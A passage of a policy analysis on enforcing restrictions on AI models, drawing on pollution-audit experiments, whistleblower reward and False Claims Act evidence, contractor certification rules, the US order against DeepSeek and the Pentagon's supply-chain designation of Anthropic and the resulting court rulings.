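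The regulator's review of the auditors was mostly a formality. Auditors and plants told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses and turned to consulting.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) tested a different auditing arrangement over two years at 473 small and medium-sized plants. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

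Under the old system, an audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a repeat measurement to show a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not due to better auditors.

The plants then polluted less. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research centre that promoted the experiment, puts the average reduction at 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

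The new system changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but they had not randomized that part. They also warned that the findings might not apply to other countries or sectors, though J-PAL considers it reasonable to expect similar results elsewhere. According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to start changing its rules to make auditors independent.

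Auditors were most likely to give false readings for the pollutants that most often led to penalties. This pattern held under both systems but was weaker under the new one. Higher penalties therefore make a false report more valuable, so a government that raises fines without checking the auditors may get more false reports along with some extra compliance.

### Paperwork without a change in conduct

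The old audits in Gujarat are a well-measured example of *cosmetic compliance*, in which a company produces the required documents without changing what it does. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure, according to repeat measurements, was 59%. According to J-PAL, auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, when only 19% were there. A regulator could have told from the reports alone that something was wrong, because so many plants would not naturally fall just below the limit.

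Internal policies are harder to check because few researchers can measure what happens inside a company as precisely as they can measure soot. In the BSA's 2018 survey, a larger share of information officers reported having a written software policy than workers reported knowing of one. This suggests that some policies never reach the staff and so can't change what they install.

AI rules may run into the same trouble. Under New York City's hiring-tool law, for instance, employers arrange and pay for the audits of their own tools. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, but worry that the audits could become "a checkbox exercise". They recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies,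 and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The Gujarat experiment supports most of this, especially the change in payment. It also suggests that accreditation achieves little by itself, because Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certificates.

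### Which findings apply to model use

The Danish finding should apply quite directly, because it concerns who else has a record. The provider of a hosted model has a log of its use, much as an employer has a record of a salary. A downloaded model on the company's own servers is closer to cash income. A model on rented servers falls in between, since the cloud company knows who rented the machines but may not know which model ran on them. A government could require cloud companies to find out and report which models their customers run. That would make such use harder to hide, but it would also give companies determined to hide a model a reason to buy their own machines.

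Random inspections would probably catch few violators. A safety inspector can see that a machine has no guard, but an inspector looking for a restricted model has to search servers and then prove which model is on them. Violations may also be rare. If 2% of companies used a restricted model, a hundred random inspections would find about two violators, at best. If inspectors followed tips instead, and 30% of the companies reported were violators, a hundred inspections could find about 30.

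Fining one company is likely to affect others less than it did among paper mills. The mills had already reported their violations and only had to learn that the regulator would punish them. A company with a hidden model could read about a fine and conclude that the regulator is strict but still can't see its servers. It would have more reason to worry if the announcement explained how the case began, for example with a complaint from a former engineer.

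Conflicts of interest should affect AI auditors just as much, but the remedy used in Gujarat would be harder to copy. There, a second team could measure the same chimney soon after the auditor had left and get a comparable reading. A company can delete a model in minutes, so a repeat check would have to come as a complete surprise or rely on logs that the company can't alter. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

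A regulator of restricted models would also struggle to tell whether its enforcement was working. Researchers could measure pollution in Gujarat and count injury claims in California, but secret use of a model has no comparable outcome to measure. If a regulator imposes a large fine and then finds fewer violations, companies may have stopped using the model or may have become better at hiding it. It would therefore be worth making a small share of inspections random and very thorough, even though most would find nothing. Like the random audits in Denmark, these inspections would give an estimate of how common violations are, which tips cannot provide.

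## What makes insiders report violations

The chance that the engineering firm gets caught using the DeepSeek model depends largely on whether one of the engineer's colleagues tells an outsider.

### The informant's decision

A colleague who is thinking about reporting the firm has to guess whether anyone will believe the report and act on it, what the reward might be, and how the firm might retaliate. The colleague may also simply think that reporting is right. For someone who weighs all of this in money, the condition for reporting is

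*qR* + *m* > *rL*

Here *q* is the chance that the report succeeds and *R* is the reward if it does. The moral motive, *m*, is what doing the right thing is worth to the colleague. The chance of retaliation is *r*, and *L* is the loss it would cause.

Suppose that a colleague who reports a violation has a 50% chance of losing their job, which would cost them $300,000 in future pay. The expected loss is $150,000. A reward of $5,000, the most the BSA offers for a typical small settlement, makes almost no difference, so only someone with a strong moral motive or a grudge would report. A 20% chance of a $1 million reward is worth $200,000, which exceeds the expected loss and is enough even for someone without those motives. A former employee has less to lose, which may be why the BSA's first three paid informants had all left their jobs.

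The risk of retaliation seems high. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) studied employees who had exposed fraud at large American companies. In 82% of the cases where the employee could be named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem would rarely appear in such a sample, so the figure overstates the risk for an ordinary complaint. It may be about right for someone who takes a serious accusation outside the company.

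For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought successful fraud cases against drug companies. The median reward was about $3 million, yet many thought their reward small compared with the damage to their careers and the years the case took. All said that money had not been their motive. People have reasons to deny a financial motive afterwards, but many of those interviewed had not planned to sue when they first complained.

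Moral motives depend partly on what other people think. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment in which employees could report a manager whose lawbreaking helped the firm and hurt the public. Cash rewards made reporting more likely and did not substantially weaken other motives. Exposing informants to public judgment made reporting more likely when the public understood the harm and less likely when it did not. This could be a problem for bans on AI models, because an engineer's colleagues may see a cheap model that works well and no obvious victim.

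Whether anyone reports a violation also depends on how many people know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programmes as a way for countries to check each other's large AI projects. It finds such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. The projects it considers use thousands of AI chips for months, whereas one engineer can install a model on a company server, although the model saves the company much money only if other people use it.

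### Protection, rewards and the right to sue

*Protection from retaliation* reduces what the informant can lose. It usually lets an employee who suffers retaliation claim reinstatement, lost wages or damages. But the employee generally has to go to court to get them, and a court can't make other employers in the industry willing to hire someone known to have reported a previous employer.

A *cash reward* gives insiders a financial reason to report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known American programme. Under a 2010 law, it pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions above $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC alone decides whether to pursue a tip.

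The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the law firm Outten & Golden's summary of the agency's report. That is an average of about $1.3 million each, but only one recipient for every 560 tips. The ratio is approximate because awards usually follow tips from earlier years and some people send many tips. The year before, the SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people.

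Payments have stayed low since. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* warned that informants might stop coming forward. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), from the same outlet, reported that by August total payments were slightly higher than in 2025, but the average award had fallen to a record low. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, so its warnings are not neutral. Still, an employee who reads that the SEC has rejected every claim for three months could reasonably expect less from the agency.

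The *right to sue on the government's behalf* lets an informant take a case to court even if officials do nothing. The main American law that grants this right is the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. Lawyers call a private person's suit under the Act a *qui tam* suit, and a person who wins one receives a share of what the government recovers. The Act also protects employees from retaliation, so it combines all three methods: protection, rewards and the right to sue.

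### A False Claims Act suit step by step

Suppose the engineering firm billed the government $2 million for its work and falsely certified that it used no DeepSeek models. A colleague who knows otherwise could take these steps.

1. The colleague, through a lawyer, files a complaint in a federal court and gives the government the evidence. The court keeps the complaint under seal, so the firm does not receive a copy.
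2. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate, and the court can give it more time. It often takes much longer, sometimes years. The department can demand documents and question witnesses.
3. The department decides whether to *intervene*, which means taking over the case. If it declines, the colleague can continue alone.
4. The firm receives the complaint and usually asks the court to dismiss it. The complaint has to describe the alleged fraud in detail, which is hard for someone who never saw the invoices or the certification.
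5. If the case survives, the two sides settle or go to trial. A firm that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.
6. The colleague receives between 15% and 25% of the money if the government intervened, or between 25% and 30% if it did not.

If a court counted the whole $2 million as the government's loss, the firm would owe $6 million before the separate penalties. The colleague would get between $900,000 and $1.5 million with the government's help, or up to $1.8 million without it. The firm would argue that the government had received working code and lost much less.

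An insider's lawsuit can take years. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it had exaggerated how ill its patients were to get more money from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The government declined to intervene, and the case went on for several years before the defendants argued that the law she sued under was unconstitutional (the Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*).

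The government can also end a suit that it declined to join. Brook Jackson accused her former employer, a contractor on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and others of fraud. The government at first let her pursue the case alone, but later had it dismissed, arguing among other things that it conflicted with public health policy. A federal appeals court upheld that dismissal on 13 November, along with the dismissal of Jackson's own retaliation claim (Willett, 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). An administration that became friendlier to Chinese models could presumably end suits over them in the same way.

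The Act can reach conduct that outsiders would rarely see. In November 2026, Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role* reported on Justice Department settlements with two large contractors over their internal diversity practices. Both cases began with private whistleblowers. Outsiders would rarely see a hidden AI model either.

The sums are far larger than anything the BSA collected. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, private persons filed a record 1,297 suits that year, while the government opened 401 investigations of its own. Suits by private persons produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion total. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of it.

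These totals include money that the government may never receive. Covington calculates in *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that six cases made up nearly 60% of the total, and that judgments worth more than $2.8 billion in three of them were on appeal. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, gives the same caution in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Covington also reports that more than $2.2 billion came from cases the government had declined to join. Much of that probably comes from one $1.64 billion judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary.

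### Whether the money works

Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds that someone outside top management brought to light, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Health care companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees can often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries.

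That gap is large, but health care differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards. For example, its employees may see false bills more often than employees elsewhere see false accounts. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody discovered.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, has a better way to isolate the effect of money. Federal appeals courts had interpreted the False Claims Act differently, which raised the reward an informant could expect in some parts of the country and lowered it in others. Higher expected rewards led to more suits. The government also investigated the suits for longer, joined a larger share of them and settled more. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak cases, the share that the government joined should have fallen.

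Rewards can also deter fraud. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis, examines several kinds of Medicare fraud that whistleblowers had exposed. It compares spending on the treatments involved with an estimate of what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits, based on spending trends for other treatments. Settlements worth $1.9 billion were followed by savings of nearly $19 billion. These were successful cases about expensive frauds, so the average suit probably saves much less. Some of the savings may also have come from doctors who stopped giving legitimate treatments for fear of another suit.

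In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the SEC's programme deterred fraud. Informants already had a financial motive to report some companies, because public pension funds from states with their own false claims laws owned shares in them. The SEC programme changed less for these companies, so Berger and Lee used them as a comparison group. They estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the other companies. This estimate is less certain than one about Medicare bills, because nobody can count frauds that stay hidden.

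In 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England advised Parliament against rewarding whistleblowers, saying there was no evidence that rewards produced more or better reports. Later studies by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee are a good reason to doubt that advice. A 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, found that rewards encourage whistleblowing (Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*).

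All of this evidence concerns large rewards for reporting fraud, where someone has usually lost money. It doesn't show that the BSA's average payment of a few thousand dollars had much effect, or that a similar payment would persuade anyone to report a restricted model.

### False tips, delay and weaker internal reporting

Most reports produce no result. The government has historically pursued about 22% of False Claims Act suits, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ launches FOCUS initiative to triage data miners* (2026). It declines some good cases for lack of staff, and informants win some of those alone. But an innocent company has to pay lawyers to answer a bad suit. The Act reduces the number of bad suits by making the informant find a lawyer, who usually gets paid only if the case succeeds and so has a reason to reject weak ones. A free tip line has no such filter, and some people will use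 it for revenge.

An angry former engineer may still have accurate information about a restricted model, and the BSA built many of its cases on reports from such people. The enforcer has to check the facts whatever the informant's motive.

A reward that grows with the damage can also tempt an informant to wait. If the engineering firm bills the government $2 million a year, a colleague with a 20% share could expect $1.2 million by suing after one year and $3.6 million by suing after three. The law discourages this by barring later suits over the same facts, so a colleague who waits may lose the reward to someone who sues first. The SEC can also cut the award of an informant who delays unreasonably. These rules work best when several people know about the violation, because a sole witness has no competitor to fear. There is little good evidence on how often informants wait.

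Companies complain that rewards make employees bypass managers who could have fixed the problem in a day. The objection is serious because an employer can often find and remove a restricted model more cheaply than a regulator can. But some evidence suggests the effect is limited. The SEC reported in 2016 that about 80% of the employees who had received awards had first raised their concerns inside the company. In the drug company study, 18 of the 22 insiders had done the same. Both figures cover only people who succeeded, and they don't show what employees would have done without a reward.

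The design of the law may matter more than the reward itself. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the SEC programme's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager doesn't get that protection, which is a reason to go to the SEC first. But if an employee reports internally and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as made on the date of the internal one. This removes most of the risk of losing the reward to someone else.

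Internal reports seem to be useful to companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from American public companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies whose employees used the hotline more faced fewer lawsuits later and paid less to settle them. The hotline may not be the cause, since well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits.

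### Suits built from public data

Many of the people now suing under the False Claims Act have never worked for the company they accuse. The Justice Department calls them *data miners*, people who search public government data for signs of fraud. DLA Piper reports that the department had already received more than 780 suits in 2026 by the spring, and that data miners have filed more than 45% of all private suits since 2024. If they filed 45% of the 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, everyone else filed about 710, close to the total for fiscal 2023. Insiders may therefore account for very little of the recent growth.

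Pandemic loans were an early opportunity for data miners because the government published borrowers' details, which anyone could compare with the eligibility rules. Pandemic loan cases from all sources have led to about 840 settlements and judgments worth more than $850 million. The loans also led to so many complaints that the Justice Department struggled to evaluate them all. AI has since made such searches easier, and Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reported in June 2026 that, according to experts, more companies were facing allegations that might be false.

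The Justice Department has chosen to prioritise among data miners rather than exclude them. In April 2026, its *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* offered them meetings at which they could explain their methods. It promised priority to those who check their findings and know the rules of the programme they are investigating. It also advised them to consider innocent explanations and to show why the data suggest that the company knew its claim was false.

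DLA Piper concludes that enforcement no longer appears to be driven solely by insiders. But insiders are likely to remain essential for restricted models, because a model on a private server doesn't appear in a public database the way a pandemic loan does. Someone mining public data might find a contractor's engineers discussing Qwen in public code or a job advertisement, but would still have to show that the company used it on government work. A well-founded complaint from one of those engineers may have to wait behind hundreds of others.

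### The constitutional challenge to private suits

Defendants argue that only the president and officials answerable to the president may enforce federal law, so Congress could not give that power to private individuals. A federal judge in Florida accepted a version of this argument in 2024 and dismissed Zafirov's suit. The judge held that someone who sues on the government's behalf is an officer of the United States, and that Zafirov had never been properly appointed.

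On 1 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, unanimously reversed that decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court did not consider Zafirov an officer because her role was personal to her and would end with the case. The court sent two other arguments back to the Florida judge, one about the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president and the other about the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. Morgan Lewis's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that the court agreed with several other appeals courts, which last considered the issue more than 20 years ago.

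Other challenges continue. The Third Circuit heard Janssen's appeal in March 2026 and then referred the case to a mediator, so the court may never rule. In the Fifth Circuit, where several judges have expressed doubts about private suits, a health care company is contesting an $8.2 million judgment, and the Justice Department is defending the law (Lyskawa (2026), in *DOJ Defends FCA's Qui Tam Constitutionality At 5th Circ*). One of these cases could eventually give the Supreme Court a chance to settle the question (Dinsmore, *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*).

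Three Supreme Court justices, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett, indicated in 2023 that they took the constitutional challenge to private suits seriously. But in May 2026 the court declined to hear Eli Lilly's constitutional challenge to a $193 million judgment (Mealey's *High Court Won't Review $193M False Claims Judgment For Qui Tam Relator* (2026)). That refusal did not settle the constitutional question, so private suits remain lawful but could still be struck down. If they were, the government could still pay for tips, as the SEC does, but informants could no longer pursue a case without the government.

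### Whistleblower laws for AI

When lawmakers have considered AI whistleblowers, they have focused mostly on those at the companies that develop the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended clear protections for whistleblowers as a way to learn more about what developers do.

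California adopted such protections in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers only employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Frontier models are those trained with very large amounts of computing power. Their developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law offers no rewards, and it would not protect anyone at the engineering firm.

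An older California statute might protect an engineer who reports a violation, since it covers employees of any company in the state who tell the authorities about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. No federal law protects private employees as generally, so an engineer in another state would depend on that state's rules or on a federal law about the particular subject.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers to the public or violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. Because the bill covers use, it would protect staff of companies that only run someone else's model. Whistleblowers could seek reinstatement and double back pay but would receive no reward. Congress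 does not appear to have passed the bill as of December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.

In the European Union, the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Informants can report anonymously and in any official EU language, but they are not paid for reporting. The channel is mainly for people with a professional connection to a model provider. Someone at a company that only uses models would normally report to a national authority instead. The European Commission said that, from 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections would cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, including those who do not work for developers.

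The only proposal that includes a reward is about AI hardware. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines the Commerce Department collects for export violations they report. It targets the smuggling of advanced AI chips to countries such as China. An employee of any company could presumably report an export violation, but running a downloaded Chinese model in the United States is not an export violation. This bill does not appear to have become law either.

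| Law or proposal | Does it cover staff of companies that only use models? | Does it pay? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No | Bill, apparently not passed |
| EU AI Office channel | Not its main purpose, though general EU protections can apply | No | Open |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Only for reports of export violations | Yes, 10% to 30% of fines | Bill, apparently not passed |

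The engineer's colleagues are in a much better position if their firm works for the government, because they can use the False Claims Act. It offers protection, a possible reward of a million dollars or more, and a way to proceed without official help. If the firm has instead broken a promise to a private customer not to use DeepSeek, or ignored a developer's licence, they may have no protection. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and breaking a contract is usually not a crime or a regulatory offence.

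## Bans enforced through government contractors

A government can't easily inspect a company's servers, but it can refuse to do business with companies that use a forbidden product. In the United States, contractors promise in writing to keep certain products out of their government work. A contractor that knowingly makes a false promise to get public money can be liable under the False Claims Act. Congress used this method against Chinese telecommunications equipment, and in 2026 the Trump administration used it against two AI developers, DeepSeek and Anthropic.

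### From a named supplier to a signed promise

The main law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It created a council of federal agencies that studies risky suppliers and can recommend a ban to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. A legal article on Mondaq explains that each official can then issue an order for the information systems under their authority. An *exclusion order* stops agencies from buying a supplier's products, and a *removal order* makes them take out the ones they already have. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order in September 2025, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

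These orders bind agencies, and clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, extends them to companies through their contracts. The law firm PilieroMazza explains that the clause forbids contractors to provide a banned product or to use one in performing the contract. Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists the other main duties. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they use the product, report any use within three business days of finding it, plan how to reduce the risk, and put the clause into their subcontracts.

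The government has been reorganizing these rules. In the version that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has adopted, Part 40 brings together the bans on particular suppliers, including the TikTok ban and the orders under the 2018 Act. In July 2026, Mayer Brown still cited the older clause as the source of contractors' duties.

The duty to inquire is limited. The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the company already has, and it expressly does not require an audit. If the engineering firm's managers checked their purchasing records, they would find nothing about DeepSeek, because the model was free. They might satisfy the clause without checking any servers. But a court might decide that the firm already had the information, since its engineers knew about the model.

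A company that bids for a contract also has to state that it has made this inquiry and does not plan to use a banned product. A *certification* is a signed statement to a customer or government that a company has followed a rule, and it carries liability if it is false. To win a False Claims Act case, the government, or an insider suing on its behalf, has to show that the contractor knew the certification was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation did not matter. An agency that lets some contractors keep a banned model for convenience could therefore make it harder to sue others.

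The BSA asked a company to count its software only after someone had accused the company. A contractor has to certify before anyone accuses it, so a manager who would rather not know what the engineers have installed must either ask them or sign without asking, which may count as reckless.

### The ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019 covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. From August 2019, agencies could not buy this equipment. From August 2020, they also could not sign a contract with a company that used it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if the company used it only for private work. A builder with Hikvision cameras in its own warehouse could be barred from a contract to repair a federal office.

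The government expected the second rule to cost contractors billions of dollars in the first year, because they had to check equipment that had nothing to do with their federal work. The Defense Department soon obtained a waiver, lasting until September 2022, that let it keep buying low-risk goods from companies that still used the banned equipment.

Compliance is harder to judge than cost because contractors mostly report on themselves. Hikvision and Dahua, another of the five companies, also made cameras that other companies sold under their own brands, so even an honest contractor could miss them. A contractor could similarly miss a restricted model inside another vendor's software.

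Section 889 could do little about companies without federal contracts. The House Homeland Security Committee says the House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012. According to the Homeland Security Committee, telephone carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually paid to replace it. Fining small rural carriers instead might have put them out of business and left their customers without telephone service.

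### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek under the 2018 Act on 24 July 2026. DHS published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", unless they seek an exception.

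An agency that wants an exception must ask for it within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a critical mission. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. DHS did not explain in the notice how agencies should count the 60 days.

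The order does not cover national security systems, but the defence authorization act of December 2025 had already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that a law passed the same month also covered the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The defence act also required the Pentagon to write security standards for AI and apply them through its contracts with companies that build or host AI for the military.

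The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. The order would affect the engineering firm only if the firm worked for a civilian agency under a contract containing the clause. Even then, the firm could probably keep using DeepSeek for its private customers.

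Most of the risks that DHS lists come from DeepSeek's own apps and servers. DHS warns that the servers are in China, that DeepSeek collects personal data from people who open accounts, and that prompts from government employees could end up in China. These risks don't arise when a contractor runs downloaded weights on a server in the United States. The main concern that still applies is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

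The interim precautions have a similar limitation. Until agencies have removed DeepSeek's products, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks. This could reveal an employee who uses the DeepSeek app, but not a model that runs entirely inside the network.

### The meaning of "developed using"

DHS did not define "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The phrase could cover only products that contain a DeepSeek model, or anything made with DeepSeek's help.

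| Product from another company | Covered on the narrow reading? | Covered on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that runs on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model | Yes | Yes |
| A new model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Probably not | Yes |
| An accounting program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | No | Yes |

The wording favours the broad reading, since a programmer who writes software with DeepSeek's help has developed it using DeepSeek. But the stated risks favour the narrow reading, since an accounting program doesn't send data to China just because DeepSeek suggested some of its code. DHS could still worry that the model had introduced a security flaw.

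The broad reading would be very hard to enforce. An AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product, could help identify the chatbot. But a finished accounting program usually contains no reliable sign of which AI model helped write it. To certify its product under the broad reading, a vendor would have to ask all its programmers which AI models they had used, and ask its suppliers to do the same.

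An unclear phrase also makes it harder to prove that a contractor lied. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what a company actually believed, not on whether its lawyers can later find a reasonable interpretation to excuse it. A vendor would have a good defence if it honestly adopted the narrow reading, but not if its managers had privately agreed that the broad reading was correct. A careful vendor should therefore ask the agency to state in writing which reading applies.

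The order also applies to only one developer, so a contractor that has to give up DeepSeek can switch to another Chinese model, such as Qwen or Kimi, without violating the order. In the Menlo Ventures survey, American companies spent more on Kimi than on any other open model.

### The designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic began with a disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic's usage policy forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered to drop all restrictions except these two, while the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

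In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump instructed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal decisions were narrower. In two letters that Anthropic received on 4 March, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under a military procurement law known as Section 3252 and under the 2018 Act. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

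The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere with military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael noted that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

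Anthropic replied it had no remote switch to turn Claude off and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It accused the Pentagon of retaliating against it for its views on AI safety.

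Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts reached different results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Section 3252 | Blocked the designation temporarily |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, Washington | 2018 Act | Left the designation in force during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Section 3252 | Struck down the designation |
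| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, Washington | 2018 Act | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 Act covers the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority considered this enough to show such a risk. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the Act was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest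 and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

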